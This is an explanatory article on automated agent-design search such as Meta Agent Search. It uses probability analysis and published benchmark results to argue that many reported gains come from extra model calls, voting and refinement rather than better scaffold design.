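# Extra model calls, retries and voting as hidden compute in automated agent design

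## What is automated agent-design search?

In automated agent-design search, a language model rather than an engineer builds an AI agent by writing the program around another language model. The search generates many such programs, runs each on tasks with known answers and keeps the ones that score best. Hu, Lu and Clune (2024) named the field in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* and introduced one of its first algorithms, Meta Agent Search. Researchers have since extended the idea from agents that answer exam questions to agents that repair software and work in a command-line terminal. They nearly always claim that the same model scores higher with a new program. Many of the winning programs also call the model more often than the ones they replace, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from the design and how much from the extra calls.

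### Scaffolds

A language model takes in text and returns text, and one request and its reply make up one model call. An agent also needs a program, called the scaffold, to write the prompts, store what happened earlier, run the tools the model calls and determine when the work is finished. Papers on coding agents usually call it a "harness", and *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats the two words as near-synonyms. It defines an agent as a pair (θ, Σ), where θ is the model's parameters and Σ is the scaffold, which it divides into prompts, memory, tools and control logic.

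The smallest useful scaffold makes a single call:

```
one_call(question):
    return model("Think step by step, then answer.", question)
```

A draft-critique-revise agent, simplified here from an example that Hu and colleagues published, puts a loop around the same model:

```
draft_critique_revise(question):
    answer = model("Think step by step, then answer.", question)
    repeat up to 5 times:
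        critique, correct = model("Where might this be wrong?", question, answer)
        if correct: stop repeating
        answer = model("Try again, using the critique.", question, answer, critique)
    return answer
```

In the second program, the model critiques its own draft without any outside information. The first program always makes one call, but the second makes between two and eleven (a draft, then up to five rounds of critique and revision). In the published version, each revision prompt also includes every earlier attempt and critique, so later calls are longer.

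Scaffolds can matter a good deal. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33.6% on software-engineering tasks with the SWE-agent scaffold and 53.6% with PatchPilot. For newer models the gaps shrink to a few points, and the survey attributes them to "prompt design, candidate selection, and compute scaling". Candidate selection and compute scaling both use more computation, so a "better scaffold" may simply be one that uses more of it.

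### The search loop

Meta Agent Search shows the common loop in its plainest form.

1. The experimenter fills an archive with known designs and their scores. Hu and colleagues began with hand-made ones that included a majority vote, a refinement loop and a debate (all defined below). The first examples on file therefore already included several that make many calls.
2. A language model in the role of designer, the meta-agent, reads the archive, a description of the task and a small code library for making model calls. It describes a new idea in words, then writes it as a function that takes in a question and returns an answer. It reviews its draft twice, for novelty and for mistakes.
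3. The new agent runs on a validation set, a small batch of questions with known answers: 128 in most subjects, 32 in graduate-level science. If the code crashes, the meta-agent gets up to five tries at repairing it.
4. The agent goes into the archive with its score, and the loop returns to step 2. On exam-style questions the search ran for 30 iterations per subject.

At the end of the search, the highest-scoring agent is tested on held-out tasks that played no part in designing or choosing it. Hu and colleagues set aside 800 questions for this in most subjects. This step is needed because validation scores are noisy. If an agent gets about half its answers right, its score on 128 questions has a standard error of roughly 4.4 percentage points, and luck tends to inflate the highest of 30 such scores.

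El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025), in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, call the pattern "sample-evaluate-iterate" and write it compactly. Let *A* be the archive, a set of pairs of an agent's code *f* and its scores *s*. At step *t*:

$$f_t \sim \Pi(\cdot \mid \phi(A)), \qquad s_t = \mathrm{eval}(f_t), \qquad A \leftarrow A \cup \{(f_t, s_t)\}$$

Here Π is the meta-agent and φ determines how much of the archive it receives. Hu and colleagues give it the whole archive. El and colleagues also tried giving it only the starting library, or only the seven best designs so far.

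The model that answers the questions stays frozen throughout. In Meta Agent Search, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the agents while the cheaper GPT-3.5 ran inside them, and neither learned anything in the sense of changed parameters. There are exceptions at the edge of the field: *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) describes a system that rewrites the harness and also fine-tunes the model. With a frozen model, though, any gain has to come from the scaffold or from luck, which is a large part of the method's appeal. Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, state the goal as finding the harness *H* with the highest expected reward *r* when a fixed model *M* works through tasks *x*, leaving a record τ of each attempt:

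$$H^* = \arg\max_{H}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;\tau \sim p_M(H,x)}\, r(\tau, x)$$

No term in this expression penalises model calls. A search may add one, and Lee and colleagues allow for it by keeping every harness that no other harness beats on both accuracy and the amount of text fed to the model. Hu and colleagues optimised performance alone and left cost to future work. By performance alone, an agent that makes eleven calls ranks above a one-call agent if it scores half a point higher.

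### Three families

Meta Agent Search belongs to a family of methods in which a fixed meta-agent designs progressively better agents for question answering. Closely related methods search narrower spaces. *GRAFT* (2026) lists several, including AFlow, which uses tree search to explore workflows, and DSPy, which tunes prompts and worked examples. The tasks are short, the answers are easy to mark, and a whole agent fits on a page.

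Other systems have no separate designer. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025), one coding agent both solves programming tasks and edits its own source code. It starts with two tools, one for running shell commands and one for editing files. An outer program picks a parent from an archive of agent versions, favouring those with high scores and few offspring but giving every version some chance. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark runs, proposes a feature and adds it to its own code to create a new version. If the new version compiles and can still edit code, it joins the archive. The experiment ran for 80 iterations. Zhang and colleagues make a key assumption that an agent that gets better at the benchmark should also get better at improving itself, because self-editing is a coding task. The underlying models stayed frozen, and the agent could not modify the archive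 or the rule for choosing parents.

Since early 2026 most attention has gone to rewriting whole coding-agent harnesses. *HarnessCompass* (2026) describes the practice as a meta-agent improving a harness step by step from records of the agent at work. These harnesses are much larger objects than a question-answering function. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Harness Engineering*, divide theirs into seven kinds of editable part:

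- the system prompt
- tool descriptions
- the tools' code
- middleware (code that runs between the model and its tools)
- skills, meaning reusable instructions
- settings for sub-agents
- long-term memory

The designer has also become more complex. In Lee and colleagues' system, it is a full coding agent that searches through files containing the code, scores and complete run records of all earlier candidates. A typical search tests about 60 harnesses over 20 iterations.

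Self-editing agents and harness rewriting overlap. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (Xu, 2026) starts from a 49-line file with a short prompt, one tool for shell commands and a loop that ends when the model stops calling tools. The same frozen model, running on this harness, first solves tasks and then rewrites the harness.

Papers also differ in whether they hold out tasks for the final score, which affects how far a reported gain can be trusted. *Grow the Harness, Not the Context* (2026) uses one set of tasks for experience, a second for deciding which edits to accept and a third for the final score. Xu also separates training tasks from held-out tasks. Lin and colleagues ran their search on all 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line jobs, and took their main score from the same tasks, but then tested the finished harness on a separate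 benchmark.

### Ways to spend more calls on one question

A handful of techniques recur inside searched agents, and all of them predate the searches.

Majority vote means asking the same model the same question *k* times and returning the most common answer. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced it as "self-consistency" and used 40 answers per question in its main experiments. It needs answers that a program can compare, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. When answers are long and all different, as with computer code, the agent uses best-of-*k* instead. It makes *k* attempts and keeps the one picked by a test or by a judge, which may be the same model.

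In refinement, also called reflection, the model receives its own attempt, with or without a critique, and tries to improve it. The draft-critique-revise agent above is an example. In a debate, several copies of the model answer separately, read one another's answers and then answer again. The copies often have assigned roles, such as physicist or chemist. Hu and colleagues' version has two rounds.

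All of these methods work differently when external feedback is available. External feedback is information from outside the model about whether an attempt is right, such as a failed software test, so it doesn't include the model's opinion of its own essay. An agent that refines its answer using the results of the hidden grading tests has an advantage it would rarely have in ordinary use, so anyone comparing methods needs to report which ones received those results.

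Pass@*k* measures the share of tasks that at least one of *k* attempts solves, so pass@1 is the ordinary success rate of a single attempt. A high pass@5 shows that five attempts usually include a right answer, which helps a user only if there is a way to identify it. The rules for attempts also vary. On the public leaderboard for Polyglot, a coding benchmark, pass@2 means that the agent may see the results of the real tests once before its second try. Zhang and colleagues instead reported pass@1 on Polyglot, where the agent does not see those results.

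### Two budgets

The design budget is the computation a search uses once, to propose and test candidates. The run-time budget is the computation the finished scaffold uses on each new question. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) draws the same distinction in money, between fixed and variable costs. El and colleagues write the total cost for *n* questions as $C_0 + n \cdot C_i$, where $C_0$ is the cost of design and $C_i$ is the cost of each answer.

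Testing usually takes up most of the design budget. One run of Meta Agent Search cost about $300 to $500, and most of that went to running the candidate designs. Testing thirty designs on 128 questions produces 3,840 answers, which would take 42,240 calls if every design used eleven calls per question. The meta-agent needs three calls per design plus at most five for repairs, or no more than 240 in all. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) likewise treats the cost of writing a scaffold as almost negligible compared with the cost of evaluating it.

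Either budget can raise a score. Suppose, for example, that a one-call agent answers 60% of a company's questions correctly, and two teams each search for a better agent using 100 validation questions.

The first team's search generates 40 one-call agents that differ only in their instructions. The winner, which prompts the model to convert all units before calculating, scores 71% in validation and 66% on held-out questions. The extra five points in validation were luck. Testing took 4,000 calls, and each new question still takes one. The second team's search generates a single new agent, which calls the model five times per question with the old instructions and takes a majority vote. It also scores 66% on held-out questions. Testing took 500 calls, but each new question now takes five. Including testing, the first team uses 14,000 calls to answer 10,000 questions, and the second uses 50,500.

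Both teams can report a rise from 60% to 66% with the model unchanged, but only the first has found better instructions. The second team's gain came from extra compute at run time, and the team could have got the same gain without any search by running the original agent several times and taking a vote on its answers.

In practice, a searched agent often has both new instructions and extra calls, and the usual safeguards only partly separate their effects. Lin and colleagues lock the model's settings so that their editing agent can't switch to a stronger model or raise the amount of reasoning allowed before a reply. The lock doesn't prevent the agent from adding a retry loop or a second reviewer, because those are edits to the harness, which the search is meant to change. *Simple Baselines* allows every scaffold up to 10 calls per question. This prevents runaway compute use, but one scaffold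 can still use ten calls where another uses one.

Users may gladly pay for extra calls, and a search might find a way of using ten calls that beats a plain vote over ten answers, which would be a real advance in design. But higher accuracy alone doesn't show whether a search has found a better design or an agent that spends more on each question, because simply retrying also raises accuracy. Kapoor and colleagues make this point even for readers who don't care about cost. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) make the same point about the newest family of systems in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*. They found no earlier work that compared those systems with simple repeated attempts on the same budget.

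## Why does calling a model more often raise its score?

Language models generate text partly at random, so a model that answers a question correctly on one call may get it wrong on the next. An agent that calls the model several times has several chances to get a correct answer, and if it can tell good answers from bad ones, it will score higher than an agent that calls the model once. The size of the gain depends on how the agent arrives at its final answer.

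### Best-of-k

Suppose one call answers a given question correctly with probability *p*, and that calls are independent of one another. All *k* calls then fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. An agent with a perfect checker, which recognises a right answer whenever there is one, fails only in that case. It succeeds with probability

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With a perfect checker to pick out a correct answer, five independent attempts raise the chance of getting a question right from *p* = 0.6 to 0.990, or from *p* = 0.3 to 0.832. Extra attempts never lower that chance.

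Software tests and proof checkers come fairly close to this ideal. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) let the model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct make up to 250 independent attempts at each problem in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports from open-source software. The model solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt. With 250 attempts, it solved 56% at least once, a measure (pass@*k*) known in the paper as "coverage". The best single-attempt system of the time solved 43%. The researchers counted an attempt as successful if it passed the benchmark's own tests, so an agent without those tests couldn't have reached 56% this way.

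The formula applies to a single question. Across a benchmark *p* varies, so coverage is the average of 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* over all the questions, which can be far lower than the formula gives for the average *p*. In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's small model GPT-5.4 nano on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. One attempt solved 67.0% of the tasks, eight attempts covered 79.0%, and sixteen covered 79.2%. Eight attempts would have covered 99.99% if every task had *p* = 0.67. The model seems to fail about a fifth of the tasks nearly every time. Sunkaraneni and colleagues call a task where *p* is exactly zero a blind spot, and more attempts will not help there.

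An agent without the hidden tests has to choose among its patches some other way. In the same experiment, some model calls criticised each of the eight patches and others compared the survivors in pairs. The patches these judges chose solved 76.4% of the tasks, a gain of 9.4 points out of the 12 that a perfect checker would have gained. Judges did worse on patches from another model, Qwen3.6-27B. At least one patch was right on 79.2% of the tasks, but the judges' choices solved only 67.0%, or 69.6% once the judges could read the rest of the code. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports smaller gains of between 1.1 and 2.4 points on three versions of SWE-bench, from three parallel attempts with the model checking its own work.

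### Majority vote

A majority vote needs no checker. Take a question with only two possible answers and an odd number of calls. The vote is right when more than half of the calls are right, which happens with probability

$$\sum_{i=(k+1)/2}^{k}\binom{k}{i}\,p^i(1-p)^{k-i}$$

For *k* = 5 and *p* = 0.6, the terms for three, four and five right answers are 0.346, 0.259 and 0.078, which add up to 0.683. At *p* = 0.3 the same sum is only 0.163. Voting makes the answer the model gives more often even more likely to be the final one, whether or not it is right.

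The effect of voting on a benchmark score depends on the mix of questions as well as on average accuracy. Suppose a single call has a probability *p* = 0.9 of being correct on half the questions and *p* = 0.3 on the other half, for an average accuracy of 0.600. A majority vote of five calls raises accuracy on the easy half to 0.991 but lowers it on the hard half to 0.163, so the average falls to 0.577.

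*Are More LM Calls All You Need?* (Chen, Davis and colleagues, 2024) shows that accuracy on such mixtures can rise and then fall as calls increase. One of its examples combines questions at *p* = 0.85 with questions at *p* = 0.4. With half of each, the formula gives an accuracy of 0.625 for one call and 0.646 for three, after which accuracy declines towards 0.5. The paper reports the same rise and fall in an experiment where GPT-3.5 checked factual claims with up to 1,000 calls per claim.

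Voting can raise a model's average accuracy while making it less likely to answer most questions correctly. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 answers from each of two small models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Compared with a single call, voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because a few questions gained a lot (up to 70 points).

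### Scattered mistakes and shared ones

Most questions have more than two possible answers, and this helps voting. Take *p* = 0.3 again, but suppose no two wrong answers ever match. Two right answers out of five are then enough to win. If only one call is right, all five answers differ and a random pick is right one time in five. The vote succeeds with probability 0.544 instead of 0.163. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that a vote over enough calls settles on the right answer whenever that answer is more common than any single wrong one, even if most of the answers are wrong.

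The table gives the probability of a right answer for each case worked out so far.

| Questions | One call | Vote of five, two possible answers | Vote of five, wrong answers never match | Five attempts, perfect checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = 0.9 | 0.900 | 0.991 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| *p* = 0.6 | 0.600 | 0.683 | 0.928 | 0.990 |
| *p* = 0.3 | 0.300 | 0.163 | 0.544 | 0.832 |
| Half at 0.9, half at 0.3 | 0.600 | 0.577 | 0.772 | 0.916 |

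Wang and colleagues based self-consistency on the same idea. They expected different lines of correct reasoning to reach the same answer, and faulty ones to reach a range of answers. Sampling 40 answers per question raised the score of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, from 56.5% to 74.4% with the same prompts. The gain from choosing among more answers eventually levels off. When Brown and colleagues raised the number of samples from 100 to 10,000 on a harder set of maths problems, a small Llama model's coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. The accuracy of the answers chosen by voting or by trained scoring models rose by less than one point.

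Newer models often reason at length before they answer, which affects voting in two opposite ways. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models on five benchmarks with reasoning switched on and off. With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same question matched more often in all ten comparisons, which should weaken voting. For the smaller model on MATH-500, the rate rose from 0.38 to 0.51. But reasoning also cut the share of questions that the models got wrong more than half the time, from 37% to 14% on average, so there were fewer questions on which matching errors could decide the vote.

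Across eight models on MATH-500, taking eight samples instead of one closed about a quarter of the gap to a perfect score, for both reasoning and non-reasoning models. The reasoning models gained 1.1 points and the others 3.5, since the reasoning models had less room to improve. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) describes what happens as that room shrinks: a model that solves 98% of MATH-500 in one pass needs only one sample for most of the problems.

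Errors can also go together across voters, because a question that is hard for one call tends to be hard for the next. A standard formula from survey statistics turns this into an effective number of independent votes,

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\varphi}$$

where φ is the average correlation between two voters' errors across the questions. In the mixture of questions at 0.9 and 0.3, φ is 0.375 (the variance of *p*, 0.09, divided by 0.6 × 0.4), so five votes are worth two. However many calls the agent makes, the number never passes 1/φ, or about 2.7. *Odds Law* (2026) gives the case of φ = 0.1, where a thousand votes are worth about ten. It also proves that correlation only slows a two-way vote down if *p* stays above one half on every question. The damage comes from questions where shared errors push *p* below that line.

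Voting across different models helps little when they make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine votes worth about 2.2 independent ones. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, while Kohli estimates that nine independent voters with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a vote of fifteen models answered 84.3% of multiple-choice questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. At least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4% of the questions, but models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

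A vote can't return an answer that no call produced. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) collected 16 answers per question from three open reasoning models on 150 competition-maths questions. The vote was right 78.4% of the time. When it was wrong, the right answer appeared among the 16 in only 43% of cases, so even perfect selection could not have corrected the other 57%.

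For an agent that uses tools, every extra vote means repeating a whole run. In *What Moves the Pareto Frontier in Tool-Using Agents?*, Simhadri (2026) ran an agent built on Gemini 2.5 Flash three times per question and took a vote, which roughly tripled the text processed. Accuracy rose from 38.3% to 44.4% on HotPotQA, whose questions need facts from several articles, and from 75.7% to 79.2% on GSM8K. On FEVER, a fact-checking benchmark, it rose from 62.2% to 63.3%, which is well within the variation between repeated experiments.

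### Refinement

A second pass over an answer may repair a mistake or spoil something that was right. Let *A* be the accuracy of the first answers, *R* the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and *H* the share of right answers that it spoils. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, writes the change in accuracy as

$$\Delta=(1-A)\,R-A\,H$$

If revision repairs 40% of wrong answers (*R* = 0.4) and spoils 10% of right ones (*H* = 0.1), it adds 15 points when the model's initial accuracy *A* is 0.5. At *A* = 0.9 it lowers the score by 5 points, because there are nine right answers to spoil for every wrong one to repair. A critique step that helps a weak model can therefore hurt a strong one, even if it is just as good at finding mistakes in both.

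The best-known early evidence comes from Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They asked GPT-4 to review and revise its own answers to GSM8K problems with no outside information. Accuracy fell from 95.5% with one call to 91.5% after one round of revision and 89.0% after two rounds, which took five calls in total. When they used the answer key to stop the loop as soon as an answer was right, accuracy rose to 97.5%. Stopping there sets *H* to zero because no right answer can be revised into a wrong one, so accuracy can't fall. Huang and colleagues traced several earlier reports of successful self-correction to this use of the answer key.

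"Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet" describes two ways that refinement can look better than it is. One is to compare a refinement method that uses several calls with a single call. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 scored 83.0% with debate and 88.2% with a majority vote, each using nine responses. The other is to start from a poor prompt. On a writing task with required words, revision raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1 when the first prompt left out some of the instructions. A fuller first prompt scored 81.8 in one call, and revising those answers lowered the score to 75.1.

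Results on newer models are more mixed. Zhang tested 29 open models and found that revision without feedback lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, in 10 of 28 on GSM8K and in 9 of 26 on a test of causal reasoning. Some gains were very large. Llama-3.1-8B went from 17.4% to 43.0% on GSM8K, even though revision made 19.1% of its right answers wrong. Its starting score was very low for that model, so part of the gain may have come from making up for a weak first prompt or fixing badly formatted answers.

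Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, make the best case for having a model revise its own answer. Pooling five models, they found gains on every benchmark. The largest was on SAT problems, logic puzzles whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, where Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 75.6% to 93.6%. Revision changed at most 2.1% of all SAT answers from right to wrong, compared with up to 13.25% on general reasoning and expert-knowledge questions. The strongest model, Gemini Pro, gained only one or two points on those questions. Stav and colleagues didn't test whether another independent sample would have done as well as the revision. Simhadri's figures allow that comparison for one model. On GSM8K, a single revision step reached 85.9% with 28% more text, while the three-run vote reached 79.2% with three times as much. On HotPotQA and FEVER,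 the same step added about one point.

External feedback improves both terms of Zhang's formula. A failed software test shows that something is wrong and often where, which raises *R*. An agent that stops when the tests pass leaves most right answers alone, which lowers *H*. A critique from a separate model call isn't external, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out, because that call uses much the same record as the first.

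Ma and Zhang changed a majority vote only if enough of eight further attempts agreed on another answer. When the same model made these attempts by reasoning further, the vote rarely changed. When the model wrote programs and a computer ran them, requiring six of the eight to agree corrected 2.6 wrong votes per 100 cases and changed no correct ones. The model could still misread the problem as easily when writing code as when reasoning in prose, and Ma and Zhang don't claim that running the code caused the better result.

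Feedback can also mislead, since a test with the wrong expected value will push each revision further from working code. Some reported gains also depend on the answer key. In Simhadri's study, a loop of critique and retry was the most accurate method on HotPotQA (46.0%) and FEVER (78.4%), but the loop stopped when the answer matched the key. Simhadri says accuracy would be lower without this check.

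### An easy gain for a design search

A search that ranks designs by accuracy alone tends to find these gains. At *p* = 0.6 with two possible answers, running the current best agent five times and taking the majority vote adds 8.3 points. That is nearly twice the standard error of a score on 128 validation questions, so the search has a fair chance of detecting it. The change takes a few lines of code and no insight into the task, while finding a better way to solve the problem is usually much harder.

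Voting and refinement sometimes fail, but this does little to stop the search from adding calls. The search tests every candidate and keeps the high scorers, so it drops a critique loop that spoils right answers and keeps a vote that helps. It may also keep extra calls that did nothing but happened to coincide with a lucky score. Cost plays no part in the ranking, so nothing later removes those calls.

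Penalizing computation can change which design wins. If the search ranks designs by accuracy minus a penalty for each call, the vote of five in this example beats a single call only when the penalty is below about 0.02 per call, because its gain of 0.083 is spread over four extra calls. In *LLMs Improving LLMs*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) included such a penalty in their objective and told the designing agent to reduce the text generated as well as raise accuracy. The search produced a rule for when to start, continue or abandon a line of reasoning. On average over four small models, one setting of the rule scored 45.3% on competition maths and generated about 69.5% less text than a 64-sample vote, which scored 45.2%.

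## What do meta-agent searches find when they report a better agent?

The winning agents of the early searches are mostly built from known parts: several drafts, critics, revisions and a final choice among the results. Some also include steps that a plain vote lacks, such as running code or rewriting the answer in the expected format. The two searches covered here, Meta Agent Search and AFlow, both date from 2024 and mainly ran their agents on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini. Those models are long out of date, so the scores are now only of historical interest. But both papers print the code of some winning agents, so readers can count the model calls.

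### What Meta Agent Search reported

Hu and colleagues started with ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. They used only easy puzzles with grids of at most five by five squares, keeping 20 puzzles for validation and 60 for testing, and ran the search for 25 iterations. Each agent had to write a program that turns the input grid into the output grid. They also ran separate searches on four sets of exam-style questions: DROP (reading comprehension), MGSM (school maths in several languages), MMLU (general knowledge) and GPQA (graduate-level science).

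| Benchmark | One call | Vote of five | Best hand-made agent | Search over prompts only | Meta Agent Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 6.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 (vote) | not run | 13.7 |
| DROP | 64.2 | 64.4 | 65.8 (assigned role) | 69.1 | 79.4 |
| MGSM | 28.0 | 28.2 | 39.0 (debate) | 30.6 | 53.4 |
| MMLU | 65.4 | 65.9 | 65.9 (vote) | 67.6 | 69.6 |
| GPQA | 29.2 | 30.5 | 31.6 (refinement) | 32.9 | 34.6 |

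All figures are percentages of correct answers, except those for DROP, which are F1 scores out of 100, which give partial credit for partly correct answers.

The gains on DROP and MGSM are far too large to be due to chance. The gains on MMLU and GPQA are small, and the discovered agents' 95% intervals overlap with those of the best hand-made agents. Hu and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 didn't know enough to answer many of those questions, in which case no arrangement of calls would help much.

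The prompt-only column comes from OPRO, an earlier method that rewrites only the agent's instructions. OPRO achieved more than half of Meta Agent Search's gain over a single call on MMLU and GPQA, about a third on DROP and a tenth on MGSM. Better wording could therefore account for much of the gain on MMLU and GPQA, the two benchmarks where the full search gained least.

On ARC, the intervals for the best agent (9.8 to 17.6) and the five-sample vote (4.8 to 11.2) overlap slightly. This doesn't rule out a real difference, but the evidence for one is weaker than it looks from the intervals. Each agent tried the same 60 puzzles five times, yet the intervals are about as narrow as they would be for 300 different puzzles. Attempts at the same puzzle tend to succeed or fail together, so scores on a new set of puzzles could vary more than these intervals imply. Hu and colleagues also ran every discovered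 agent on the test puzzles and chose the three with the highest test scores for their comparison, which tends to inflate the best agent's score.

### Inside the best ARC agent

The meta-agent named its best ARC design the "Structured Feedback and Ensemble Agent". In outline, the published code does this:

```
best_arc_agent(puzzle):
    write 5 draft programs                              # 5 calls
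    run each on the puzzle's examples
    keep drafts that solve at least one example
    for each draft kept:
        get a general, "human-like" critique            # 1 call
        get critiques from 3 "experts"                  # 3 calls
        revise 3 times, running each revision           # 3 calls
    take the 3 programs that solve the most examples
    write a final program after reading those 3         # 1 call
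```

The agent makes 6 + 7*m* calls, where *m* is the number of drafts that survive the first filter. That is 6 calls if every draft fails and 41 if all five survive (5 drafts, 5 general critiques, 15 expert critiques, 15 revisions and 1 final decision). The average may be well below 41, because GPT-3.5 was bad at these puzzles and many of its drafts probably solved none of the examples. The voting baseline makes five calls to write answers and at most one more to combine them. The refinement baseline, Self-Refine, makes up to 11 calls in its general form.

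The agent can also check its work by running its draft programs on the solved examples that come with every ARC puzzle. A program that fails on them is almost certainly wrong, so the check provides external feedback, and it uses no model calls. Hu and colleagues built the baselines in the same framework, so all of them could have used this check, but Hu and colleagues don't specify which ones did. If the voting baseline didn't, the searched agent had better information as well as more calls.

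Five drafts and a good filter could in principle account for the whole rise from 6.0% to 13.7% without any critics. A single call solved 6% of the test puzzles, so five independent drafts could include a correct program for at most 27% of them (1 − 0.94⁵). The actual share is surely lower, because some puzzles are much harder than others, but it could still exceed 13.7%.

The three expert critics, which judge efficiency, readability and simplicity, may not have helped much. A blogger who reviewed the paper on emptysqua.re points out that ARC checks only whether the output grid is right, so a program's efficiency and readability don't affect the score. The reviewer thinks the simplicity expert might help, since a simpler program may be less likely to fit the examples by accident, and suggests removing the experts one at a time to find out.

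The code gives another reason for doubt. Before each revision, it joins the critiques and test results into one text, splits the text into words and removes the duplicates. According to a comment in the code, this is meant to avoid redundancy, but it also destroys the word order. The model therefore revises its program using a jumble of words such as "loop", "not" and "efficient", which may still contain some hints but can't convey detailed advice.

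The revision step is also flawed, because the agent replaces a program with its revision whenever the revision solves at least one example, even if the old program solved more. Three rounds of revision can therefore make a good draft worse. The gain more plausibly comes from the number of programs written and the tests on the examples, though confirming this would require an experiment that removes each part separately.

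Hu and colleagues also ran their three best ARC agents on other models. The third, "Dynamic Memory and Refinement Agent", scored 12.7% on GPT-3.5.

| Agent | GPT-3.5 | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote of five | 8.0 | 5.3 | 19.7 | 26.3 |
| Self-Refine | 6.7 | 6.3 | 23.0 | 39.3 |
| Structured Feedback and Ensemble | 13.7 | 5.0 | 30.0 | 38.7 |
| Dynamic Memory and Refinement | 12.7 | 9.7 | 37.0 | 48.3 |

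The 41-call agent beat Self-Refine on GPT-4o but scored slightly lower on both Claude models, so its elaborate feedback brought no measurable benefit there. The third agent beat both baselines on every model. Hu and colleagues say it has simpler feedback but more refinement, and suggest that the stronger models could judge and improve their answers without such complex feedback. This is some evidence that the design carries over to other models, although the comparison again lacks call counts.

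Another printed example, the "Multi-Step Peer Review Agent", makes 21 calls. Four experts answer the question, three critics with other specialities review each answer, each expert revises, and a last call decides the final answer. The "Verified Multimodal Agent", which the search found on MGSM, makes only three calls: one to describe the problem in visual terms, one to check that description and one to solve the problem.

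### Why the search kept adding calls

Meta Agent Search ranked designs by accuracy alone, and its set-up also pushed the meta-agent towards larger designs in more specific ways.

The meta-agent's archive held a vote, a refinement loop and a debate from the start. By the third iteration on ARC, the meta-agent had combined several of these ideas into one design that wrote several answers, refined them and merged the best. Later designs tended to build on it. Diverse feedback appeared in iteration 5, expert critics in iteration 11 and simulated human feedback in iteration 12. The best agent contains all of these, and each kind of critic adds at least one call for every surviving draft. Hu and colleagues present this accumulation as a strength of the method, because ideas that didn't score well at first became useful later, but it also increases the number of calls.

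The instructions also encouraged novelty. They told the meta-agent to maximise performance by proposing "interestingly new agents", to borrow from research papers and to "THINK OUTSIDE THE BOX". When the meta-agent reviewed its designs for novelty, it had to replace any that weren't innovative. One line of the review instructions asked it to look for redundant code and unnecessary steps. But the same instructions warned against being too similar to the previous agent, and an old design with two critics removed looks a lot like the original.

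The code library probably mattered too. For exam-style questions, it mainly provided ways to write a prompt, call the model and pass the reply to another call. With these tools, a meta-agent will often implement a new idea by adding another call. The blog review notes that the results closely resemble human institutions such as peer review and expert committees. It suggests that GPT-4's training as a coding assistant may explain why the ARC agent favors readable code.

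Hu and colleagues also repeated the exam-style searches with an empty archive instead of a seeded one, and the resulting agents still beat every hand-made baseline. They scored 73.9 on DROP, 68.5% on MMLU and 32.7% on GPQA, all somewhat lower than with the seeds. On MGSM, the agent scored 67.5%, which is 14.1 points higher than with the seeds. Hu and colleagues suggest that the search explored more varied ways of reasoning without examples. Two runs of the same search may also produce very different agents, and the reported comparison can't separate these explanations.

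### The maths gain that voting doesn't explain

The MGSM results are the strongest evidence that Meta Agent Search did more than rediscover voting. Its best agent scored 53.4%, compared with 28.0% for a single call. Five votes added only 0.2 points, and there is no obvious reason why ten or twenty would add 25. Debate added 11 points, so some ways of using extra calls helped much more than others. Hu and colleagues argue that GPT-3.5 had the knowledge to solve these problems, and that well-designed agents could correct its mistakes in reasoning and arithmetic.

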